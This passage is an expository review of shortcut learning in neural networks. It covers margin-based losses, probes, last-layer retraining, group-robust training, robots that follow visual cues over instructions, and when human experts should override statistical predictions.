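Shah's theorem describes the early part of training. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute the neglected evidence's failure to catch up later to the log-loss. This loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. When some set of weights can classify every training case correctly, a linear model trained this way drifts towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every case a margin of at least 1.

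That preference favours large cues. In the two-cue example, a model that uses only the first cue needs a weight of 0.25 to reach a margin of 1, while a model that uses only the second needs a weight of 1. The squares of these weights are 0.0625 and 1. The sum of squared weights is smallest at a = 4/17 and b = 1/17, the same 4-to-1 ratio that gradient descent produced.

Puli and colleagues studied a harder case, in which one cue always matched the label and the shortcut matched it in 90% of training cases. The shortcut was ten times as large as the reliable cue, and the input also contained 298 columns of random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 cases classified all of them correctly, but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the reliable cue would have scored 100% on both. The trained model used the shortcut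 for most cases and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Their proof that this happens assumes a linear model, few exceptions, a large enough shortcut and enough columns of noise.

They changed the loss so that it stops falling and starts to rise once a margin passes some threshold. A model that relies on the shortcut has large margins where the shortcut is right and small ones where it is wrong, so pushing all the margins towards the same value pushes the model towards the reliable cue. They tried four such losses on three standard datasets. In one, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% with the ordinary loss to between 75.9% and 80.5% with the new ones. The other two datasets showed similar gains, though each figure averages only two training runs.

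A loss that favours equal margins helps only if the training data includes exceptions, where the easy cue doesn't match the label. In the two-cue example, every training case already has the same margin, so the loss has nothing to correct. Similarly, if every training scan of a collapsed lung showed a tube, and no other scan did, this loss would not push the model to rely on the air instead of the tube.

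### A game between training examples

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) present a theory that emphasizes how many examples the model sees at each step. They treat each training example as a player in a game that can push the network towards either the "core" feature, which is always correct, or the shortcut. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. They prove that all the players end up with the shortcut strategy if every step uses the whole training set, but with the core strategy if each step uses a small random batch. In a small batch, most of the examples may happen to push towards the core feature, and the payoff for doing so is then higher.

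The proof needs strong assumptions. The network already contains two separate parts, one for each feature. Each example has only two strategies, which are equally strong and independent, and the loss is squared error. The researchers tested the idea on coloured images of digits, in which colour matched the label 90% of the time. The examples' effects on the network still grouped by colour after training on the whole set at once, but grouped by digit after training in batches of 128. When the researchers retrained only the network's last layer, they could recover either feature, so a cue that does not control the output may still be present inside the network.

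On new images with the same colour pattern, where colour was still a good guide, accuracy was only slightly higher with small batches (98.1%) than with the whole set (97.1%). Small batches are already standard practice, and models trained with them still learn shortcuts. Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search and found no setting that helped. Batch size cannot matter in the two-cue example, because every training case produces the same step. The theory may explain why some trained models rely on a shortcut less than others, but it gives little reason to expect smaller batches to remove the shortcut.

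### Robots that stop following instructions

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues found the same displacement in robots (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026). The model that controls these robots turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained a two-armed robot to put a cup on a target to its left or right, depending on the instruction, with 100 demonstrations of each task. In the demonstrations, the cup was always purple when the instruction was "left" and green when it was "right". In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background of the purple-cup demonstrations. A model could therefore get every demonstration right either by following the instruction or by looking at the scene.

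The researchers then swapped the cues, for example by asking for the right-hand target with a purple cup. They ran 20 trials of each combination and counted how often the robot succeeded and how often it instead attempted the task that matched the scene. SmolVLA-V1 is a variant of SmolVLA with a different vision-language model.

| Visual cue | Model | Success, cues as in training | Success, cues swapped | Followed the cue when swapped |
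|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Colour and background | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Colour and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the instruction had no effect on which task the robot attempted. This model would have scored perfectly on a test that kept the cues as they were in training. The other rows show that not every failure comes from a shortcut. When only the cup colour was swapped, SmolVLA failed in 22.5% of trials but never attempted the wrong task.

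The two models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine the result. The differences were even larger in a simulated version where the camera angle differed between the two tasks. A model called π₀ followed the camera angle in 99% of swapped trials, while SmolVLA never did. General ability did not prevent shortcuts, since the variant built on the vision-language model with the best benchmark scores still had a high shortcut rate.

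Gerigk and colleagues also tried a fix they call task scrubbing. During training, a small second network learns to predict the task from the visual features alone, while the visual part of the model learns to make that prediction difficult. This makes the scene an unstable cue to the task, and the instruction becomes easier to use. On the real robot, SmolVLA-V1 went from 0% to 100% success with both cues swapped, and SmolVLA from 47.5% to 92.5%. The method worked less well in simulation for π₀.₅, a related model. In one of three training runs, the model still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and average success with the original cues fell from 66% to 45%.

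These results come from pairs of tasks, and the real-robot figures are based on one trained model per condition. The researchers also chose the strength of the repair partly by checking performance with the cues swapped. A developer could not do this without having already noticed the shortcut.

### What makes a cue "spurious"

Researchers often call the cue in such cases "spurious", and they mean different things by it. In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. That would rule out some useful cues. The moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness is a fair predictor of the tide although it has no effect on it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers, 65 of them closely, and found that machine learning researchers seldom apply the causal definition. They found four other meanings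 in use, all of which fit the metal token on the X-rays:

- Relevance: the token has nothing to do with pneumonia.
- Generalizability: the rule fails at new hospitals.
- Human-likeness: a doctor would not diagnose pneumonia that way.
- Harmfulness: a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient.

Other cues satisfy some of these tests and fail others. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so a comment that mentions such a group is more likely to be abusive, and this may well remain true. But a filter that relies on the mention will also block innocent comments, so the cue is harmful even if it generalizes. A program that screens job applicants exactly as a human recruiter would might copy the recruiter's prejudices. A diagnostic model meant to outperform doctors may have to use signs that doctors don't. Readers therefore learn little from a paper that reports removing "spurious" cues unless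 it specifies which of these tests the cues failed.

Another difficulty with generalizability is that it depends on where the model will be used. Bell and Wang observe that if a correlation had to hold under every possible future condition, every correlation would be spurious. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, shape, number of white pixels and position each identified the object, and the network used position. People expect it to use shape, but the training pictures give no reason to prefer shape.

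The two-cue example has the same symmetry. If the second cue reverses in use instead of the first, the model that relies on the first is always right, and a model that had learned only the second would always be wrong. The training data do not show which cue will reverse, so it is fair to object that calling the first cue a shortcut criticises the model for failing under conditions that nobody specified. A hospital that planned to use the pneumonia model only on its own patients could ignore the failures elsewhere.

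The hospital would still have a reason to object, because all its patients have the same token. A model that relies on the token neglects the evidence that could distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. The robot's developers have an even stronger objection, since an instruction is meant to determine what the robot does. In Shah's experiment with the less accurate simple cue, the networks gave up about five points of accuracy even though the conditions never changed, but that result comes from artificial data. For most real models, whether a neglected cue matters depends on conditions that a developer has to specify and then test.

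## Whether the neglected evidence is lost or only unused

When a network's output does not respond to a piece of evidence, the network may have discarded the information, or it may still encode it but give it almost no weight. Gradient starvation, for example, can leave a weaker cue encoded but barely used. How much of the network a developer has to retrain depends partly on which of the two has happened.

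Take the collapsed-lung detector that relies on drainage tubes. Like other networks, it processes a scan in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations. The last layer multiplies each activation it receives by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it receives only two: t, which is 1 if the scan shows a tube, and a, which is 1 if the scan shows air outside the lung. The detector reports a collapse when this score is positive:

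score = 5t + 0.1a − 2.5.

The woman in the emergency department has no tube yet, so t = 0 and a = 1. Her score is −2.4, and the detector misses the collapse. Without the air her score would be −2.5, so the air barely affects it, even though a records the air perfectly. Changing the weights on t and a to 0 and 5 would raise her score to 2.5 without any change to the earlier layers.

Another detector might lose the information about the air in an earlier layer. Its last layer receives activations h(x) from her scan and h(x′) from a copy with the air edited out. If h(x) = h(x′), both scans get the same score whatever the last layer's weights are, so fixing the detector requires changing the earlier layers. The edit test cannot distinguish these two detectors, because removing the air barely changes either one's score.

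### Looking inside with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To look for the air, they would run scans labeled as with or without air through the unchanged detector and record the activations at one layer. They would then train the probe to predict from those activations whether a scan shows air, and test it on new scans. If the probe predicts well, the information is present at that layer in a form that a simple classifier can read.

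A probe's success doesn't mean that the network uses the information, a limit that *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls well established. A probe can also be wrong about what is present. Air and tubes usually occur together in the detector's training data, so a probe trained on those scans might predict air by detecting the tube. To avoid this, the probe needs scans in which air and tubes occur independently. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand industrial machines, adds further checks by comparing each probe with the same probe trained on shuffled labels, on simple statistics of the raw signal, and on a network with untrained weights. A poor result doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a more flexible probe might find it.

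### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that networks often learn the evidence they neglect. They tested networks on telling waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually matches the bird. A network trained on images with 95% matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, of 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%. Another network, trained with no mismatched images, went from 38.4% to 94% with the same change. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were overriding that information.

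They also tested the kind of image that Shah and colleagues had used, with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. A probe could still read the harder half well when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. When it showed a car or truck, the hardest case, the probe read it well only if the digit didn't match the label in at least 1% of the training images. So the neglect that Shah and colleagues observed was partly a failure to use available evidence, but when the shortcut was perfect and the alternative much harder, some of the evidence never became easy to read.

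The repair follows from the probe. The developer trains the network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small set of images in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. On the bird images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background predicts the label well in that data.

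These networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Chew and Wang (2026) started from random weights in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on mismatched birds only from 67.4% to 73.3%. In another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, retraining also recovered only part of the neglected evidence. When an object's shape and surface texture suggested different classes, an ImageNet network chose the class that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

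An earlier step may also mix the evidence before it reaches the last layer. Many image networks apply each pattern detector at every position in the image and then average its outputs. Suppose one detector responds to air at one position and to a tube at another. Air alone gives the values (1, 0) at those two positions, a tube alone gives (0, 1), and both average to 0.5. If the other detectors mix them in the same way, the last layer cannot distinguish air from tubes, although the layer before the averaging could.

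Chew and Wang measured this mixing on images of digits above photographs. They replaced one half at a time and calculated how much of the change in output came from the photograph, the evidence that was always correct. The photograph's share was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. Replacing the plain average with a learned one, which can give some positions more weight than others, raised it to 95.2%, close to the 95.6% of a network trained without any shortcut. The network with the learned average still often misread the photograph, and its accuracy on the mismatched images was only 79.0%, compared with 75.6% after last-layer retraining.

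### Insensitive outputs in networks that lose nothing

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that networks can be insensitive to almost everything a person would use to identify an image. They built networks that can run backwards, reconstructing the input exactly from the final activations. The networks use some of these activations as class scores and leave the rest unused.

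The researchers took the scores from one image and the unused activations from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but received exactly the same scores as the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the visible object changed completely. The researchers also searched for such images using an ordinary network and found the same failure.

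This is extreme neglect, but a network that can reconstruct its input has lost none of the evidence in it. A new classifier trained only on the unused activations even performed better than the original. An ordinary network can lose evidence, because its layers can merge different inputs, for instance by setting all negative activations to zero. So if a network's output doesn't respond to some evidence, the network may have lost that evidence or may have kept it without using it.

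Jacobsen and colleagues also showed how a shortcut produces this insensitivity. They added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position revealed the digit. Their reversible network made no errors in training but got 57.1% of test images wrong once the pixel was gone. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the digit from the unused activations, while training the network to make that prediction fail. This pushes information about the digit into the activations that determine the output. The error rate fell to 34.7%. In a harder version, where background texture revealed the digit, it fell only from 73.7% to 60.0%.

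### Probes of language and vision models

Language models can also encode evidence that their answers don't reflect. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half were valid, and half contained one edit that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe on its activations gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one in 96% of pairs, even for argument structures absent from the probe's training data.

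Most of this information had reached the output. Before answering, the model computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no", and the gap between them ranked valid above invalid conclusions in 89% of pairs. But "yes" scored higher in every case. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other argument structures raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82% without any retraining, mostly by shifting the scores in the same way.

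The same model also had to check where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. For long paths, the probe ranked only 58% of pairs correctly, and the gap between the scores ranked 54% correctly. Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had never computed the ant's position.

Recent estimates suggest that when models answer questions about images incorrectly, they have usually encoded the necessary evidence but not used it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to check whether two such models, LLaVA and Qwen, had encoded both the object in question and the correct colour, material or shape. They estimate that the models had encoded this evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Allowing for imperfect probes, they put the lower bounds at 77.5% and 61.0%.

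*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using images that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana. Across ten models, the activations for the altered and normal images differed about as much when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) selected images that barely affected one model's answers. Probes on six models' image-processing layers distinguished altered versions of these images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because detecting that an image has changed is easier than encoding the particular fact that a question requires.

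A repair can also depend on which parts of the network are free to change. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a small network that had stopped reporting one feature of its input. Restoring a single number that sets how easily that output switches on partly brought the feature back, but this worked less well when the network's internal encoding could change too. Training only the other outputs could weaken the hidden feature, so unused evidence may become harder to recover after further training.

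### Employment tribunal claims

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could do a legal task without a shortcut. UK employment tribunals decide disputes between workers and employers, and one judgment may settle several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. The researchers collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, a model had to predict a win, a loss or some other result, such as a postponement, from a short summary of the facts and a description of the claim.

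Tribunals write their judgments after reaching a decision. Phrases such as "claimant failed to" may therefore reveal the result, even though the summaries were meant to leave it out. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing would not have such phrases.

A language model labelled the results of 32,030 claims for training, and a legal expert labelled the 1,128 test claims from the full judgments. The main analysis used a simple linear model whose inputs were the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of these as likely to reveal the result. The researchers trained one model on only the flagged phrases and another without them, and also tested the original model with those phrases masked. They also asked two doctoral students specialising in employment law to predict the results from the same summaries and descriptions.

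Scores are Macro-F1, the simple average of the F1 scores for the three types of result, multiplied by 100. The F1 score for each type is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that type that are correct, and recall R is the share of actual cases of that type that the model finds.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all phrases | 62.27 |
| Model with only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
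| Original model, flagged phrases masked at test | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Two legal experts | about 51 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that models use these phrases when they can, but still find useful signals without them. The phrases carry a lot of information. For comparison, always predicting a loss would score only about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of results as the whole collection. But a model given only the phrases can do well even if a model given the full text doesn't depend on them, because other parts of the text may carry the same information.

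Masking tests that dependence more directly, and it lowered accuracy by only 1.42 points. An accuracy of 62% measured on 1,128 independent claims has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing two models on the same claims reduces that error, but claims from the same judgment are not independent, which can increase it. The drop is therefore weak evidence of heavy reliance. However, the flagged phrases were more likely than others to have large weights, and most of the models did better on claims where the experts had noticed a giveaway. Both results support some reliance.

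It is also unclear how many of the 200 flagged phrases reveal the result. A law professor and a doctoral student checked a sample of 30 phrases, including some that the language model had not flagged. They agreed with each other on 73%, while the language model agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", may only name a type of claim, which a lawyer would know before the hearing, in which case masking it would remove legitimate evidence. Conversely, if some of the 4,800 unflagged phrases reveal results, the retrained model could still be using shortcuts. It can predict without the flagged phrases, scoring 61.62, but it may not have learned from the facts of the dispute.

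Scoring above the experts also doesn't show better legal reasoning. The model with only 200 phrases beat them too, without access to most of the facts. The full model had learned from tens of thousands of labelled claims how often particular wordings go with each result, while the experts had a suggested minute and a half per claim. The experts and the full model had the same information about each case, but not the same experience with this collection of summaries.

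Recovery after retraining also differs from recovering hidden evidence in an image network, because the phrase model is linear and has no inner layers in which unused evidence could survive. Its small loss in performance after retraining shows that the text contains many overlapping clues. To find out whether the model neglects a legally important fact, a researcher would have to change that fact in a summary and see whether the prediction changes.

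### Balancing the data

The most direct fix is to make the shortcut useless in training. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 scans: 900 show a collapse and a tube, 900 show neither, 100 show a collapse without a tube, and 100 show a tube in a patient whose lung has re-expanded. Predicting a collapse whenever there is a tube, and no collapse otherwise, is correct for 90% of them. If the developers keep 100 scans of each kind, that rule is correct only half the time, and a model has to use other evidence. This discards 1,600 scans. The developers could instead keep them all and count each of the 200 exceptions nine times.

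The developers need to know that tubes are the shortcut and which scans show one, but they don't need to know that air is the neglected evidence. They also need some exceptions, such as scans of a collapsed lung without a tube. If every collapsed lung in the collection had a tube, no weighting of the scans could separate the two, though a few new scans might be enough to retrain the last layer.

Balance also explains most of the benefit of last-layer retraining. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance of the data used for each stage. A new last layer generally helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Otherwise the tube is still at least as predictive as before, so fitting still favours it. This is consistent with the evidence from probes, because retraining works only if the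 activations still encode the air and using it improves predictions on the new data.

### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training changes the objective instead of the data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training cases into groups and minimise the largest of the groups' average losses:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ),

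where L₁ is the average loss in group 1, and so on. If the loss is 0.1 on each of the hospital's 1,800 typical scans and 2.0 on each of the 200 exceptions, the ordinary average is 0.29, which looks acceptable. The group-robust objective is 2.0, so training concentrates on the exceptions.

The method fails if the network is large enough to fit every training case, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, including those where the network does badly on new cases. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

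This again requires someone to define the groups and assign each training case to one. Just Train Twice avoids most of the labelling. It trains one network, treats the cases that network gets wrong as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these repairs on four standard tasks: the bird task, identifying blond hair (where the shortcut is gender), judging whether two sentences contradict each other (where it is words such as "no" and "never"), and detecting toxic comments (where it is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Validation data are a smaller set that developers keep aside, usually for choosing settings.

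| Method | Cases that need group labels | Birds | Hair | Sentences | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Equal-sized groups | Training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | not reported |
| Group-robust training | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

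Last-layer retraining performs about as well as group-robust training and needs far fewer labels. But all four repairs still use group labels at some stage, so someone must identify the shortcut first.

### Training on marked evidence

Another approach is to show the network where the right evidence is. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, evaluated several ways of doing this. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut for predicting the type of clothing: a coloured patch in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matched the clothing 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. They used an outline of each item to mark the right evidence.

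Two of the tested objectives use the outline to alter the training images. One also trains the network on the clothing alone, with everything else blanked out. The other hides the clothing and trains the network to be unsure. Two others use an attribution map, which estimates how strongly each pixel influences the score. One penalises influence outside the outline, and the other rewards a map that matches the outline.

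Training on the clothing alone worked best, improving accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the shortcut was assigned at random. The objectives that act on the map gained at most 1.6 points on average, even though the share of the map's weight inside the outline rose by up to 14 points. A developer who checked only the maps would have greatly overestimated how much these objectives helped. The researchers chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy with the shortcut randomised, which probably inflates all these gains.

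The tint was the hardest shortcut to remove because blanking out the background leaves it on the clothing. Hiding the clothing rarely helped, and combining all four objectives did not reliably combine their benefits. None of the objectives helped noticeably when the training images had no shortcut. When the background matched 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone improved accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but made all six explanation methods less accurate at identifying the pixels that affected the prediction.

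This repair doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, but someone must outline the relevant evidence in every training image. For the collapsed-lung detector, doctors would have to mark the air around the lung. If they didn't also mark the displaced heart, training would discourage the network from using that sign.

Chen and colleagues' masking method needs no human marks, and nobody has to know in advance which evidence the model neglects. It hides regions whose removal shifts the prediction towards a competing class, for example from goose to coot, and keeps the original label. The rest of the image must therefore contain enough evidence to support that label. The method is designed to keep only masks that preserve what the image shows, but if air were the only visible sign of a collapsed lung, masking it would train the model to predict a collapse that the scan no longer shows.

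## Information people have and the model does not

Balanced data, a new last layer and marked evidence can all help a model that neglects something in its input. They do not supply unmeasured information, meaning facts that a person can see but the model's input does not contain, such as what the woman in the emergency department told the nurse. Such facts give people a reason to overrule a model, but people who do so often make the results worse.

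### The professor's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance of his going near zero, while the table still gives 90%. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that should override a statistical prediction.

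Yet Meehl argued in the same book that formulas predict at least as well as experts. Grove and Meehl later described the comparison as one between a formal method, such as an equation or an actuarial table, and an informal conclusion that a clinician reaches "in the head". *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study in Meehl's book. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as age and whether the man had ever held a job. He predicted success on parole for anyone with a total of at least ten, then compared his predictions with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

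| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score made a prediction for every man.

Later reviews found the same pattern. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found formal methods about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. According to Recht's breakdown of its 136 comparisons, the formula was at least five percentage points more accurate in 46%, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistics and 10% favoured clinicians.

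Part of the explanation is how researchers score forecasts. When the score is an average over many cases, as with squared loss, the best forecast for people with the same recorded facts depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. A clinician who sees only the same facts can at best match that forecast. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" and describes the contest as rigged, because the best method must be statistical once everyone agrees to judge by averages.

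This argument assumes that both sides have the same information. If only the clinician knows about the leg, she can split the professor's Fridays into those with and without a broken leg, and her forecasts can beat the table's. Scoring by averages therefore doesn't explain why people who know more would still forecast less accurately. Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice things the table omits, but replied that we should count how often they are right when they claim to have found an exception.

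### When overriding pays

With a yes-or-no outcome, overriding a prediction replaces it with its opposite, so either the person or the formula is right, never both. Suppose a person overrides a share r of all cases and is right in a share q of those. Accuracy rises by rq and falls by r(1 − q), so

change in accuracy = rq − r(1 − q) = r(2q − 1).

If someone overrides the model in 10% of cases and a fraction q of those overrides are right, accuracy changes by 0.1(2q − 1), so it improves only if more than half the overrides are right. Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points if q = 0.7 and falls by 2 points if q = 0.4.

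Suppose that over 1,000 Fridays, the professor stays at home with a broken leg on 10 and goes to the cinema on 900 of the other 990. The table always predicts that he will go, so it is right 900 times. A friend who overrides it only for the broken leg is right 910 times. But suppose the friend also predicts a night at home whenever the professor looks tired, which happens on 50 Fridays without a broken leg. Tiredness is a real clue, because he stays at home on 10 of those 50 Fridays (20%), compared with about 9% of all Fridays without a broken leg. Yet the 50 extra overrides correct 10 wrong predictions and make 40 right ones wrong. The friend is then right 880 times, 20 fewer than the table, despite using two useful clues that the table omits.

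Improving on a formula by overriding it is harder when the formula is more accurate. If a formula is right 90% of the time, overrides chosen at random are right 10% of the time, so to break even a person has to find cases where the formula fails five times as often as usual. If it is right only 60% of the time, random overrides are right 40% of the time, and a little skill is enough.

If the friend had given a probability, they could have used the tiredness without losing anything, for instance by lowering the chance of a cinema trip from 91% to 80%. The threshold of one half also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose sending a patient home with a dangerous bleed is nine times as bad as an unnecessary hospital stay. Overriding a recommendation to send someone home is then the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1, so a doctor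 may be right to make such overrides even if most of them turn out to be wrong.

People also have to know when to trust their own judgment over a model's. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an experiment in which online workers predicted whether defendants would break their release terms, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. The workers' first answer was more accurate than the model's in 36% of predictions, and in 32% of those, seeing the model's answer made theirs worse. These workers had no private information about the defendants, so the result is weak evidence about experts who have such information.

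### Testing whether experts know something extra

Comparing accuracy is a poor way to find out whether people have unmeasured information, as the example of the professor's friend shows. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test for such information that does not require the expert to be more accurate than the model. They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

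Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and is based on nine facts, including blood test results, pulse and blood pressure. It omits whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's record may omit this too, but a doctor can ask. The researchers treated a decision to hospitalise as a forecast of a bad outcome. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

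Take two patients with the same nine facts. Doctors admitted one and sent the other home, and only one had a bad outcome. If the doctors admitted the right one, swapping the two decisions would turn two correct forecasts into two errors. If they admitted the wrong one, the swap would correct both. Doctors who know nothing useful beyond the nine facts should get such pairs right about half the time, as if by tossing a coin. In symbols, the test asks whether

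Y is independent of Ŷ, given X,

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the doctor's forecast and X is the set of recorded facts.

In 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the forecasts worse in 42 pairs, better in 2, and left the number of errors unchanged in the rest. If a swap were equally likely to make the forecasts better or worse, the chance of 42 or more of those 44 pairs getting worse would be less than one in a billion. The doctors were therefore almost certainly using information that no model could get from those nine facts.

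However, the effect on accuracy was small. Tossing a coin for each of those 44 pairs would produce 44 errors on average, and the doctors made 4. They therefore avoided 40 errors among 2,000 patients, which is two percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also compared the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Rule | Patients hospitalised | Accuracy | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
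|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but no hospital would want it, because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who are in danger. The doctors' accuracy is low mostly because they are cautious. The rule that matches them in catching 99% of bad outcomes does slightly worse on the other measures, although the differences are close to the margin of error. A hospital willing to catch 98% instead could send home noticeably more of the patients who don't need to be admitted.

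The result applies only to models limited to the nine facts. A model also given information about blood thinners might capture some of what the doctors knew. The decision may also have affected the recorded outcome, since a patient in hospital can get urgent treatment more easily. Alur and colleagues argue that this risk is limited because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and because they could see whether patients who had gone home came back.

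### Finding the cases where experts help

The swap test shows that doctors know something extra, but a hospital also needs to know which patients to refer to them. Comparing only identical patients doesn't get far. In a training sample of 2,893 of the same patients, there were 669 different combinations of the nine facts, most of them shared by just a handful of people. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore grouped patients whom a chosen family of models could not usefully tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the family,

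|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together, and α is a small number. If the doctors' decisions do move with the outcomes inside such a group, they add something that no model in the family provides. Suppose α is zero. Fitting a straight line from the decisions to the outcomes then reduces the group's squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)²/Var(Ŷ), compared with the best model in the family. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

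The researchers chose a family of small decision trees, with at most three questions per patient, and obtained seven groups of patients. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. But using them in every group reduced the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on 724 new patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

Consulting doctors selectively looked more promising. One policy let doctors decide for one group of patients and automated decisions for the other six groups, which covered 86% of patients. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, while the doctors alone admitted 77.0%. But it caught 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines. The researchers also compared 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, so the policies that looked best would probably do worse on new patients.

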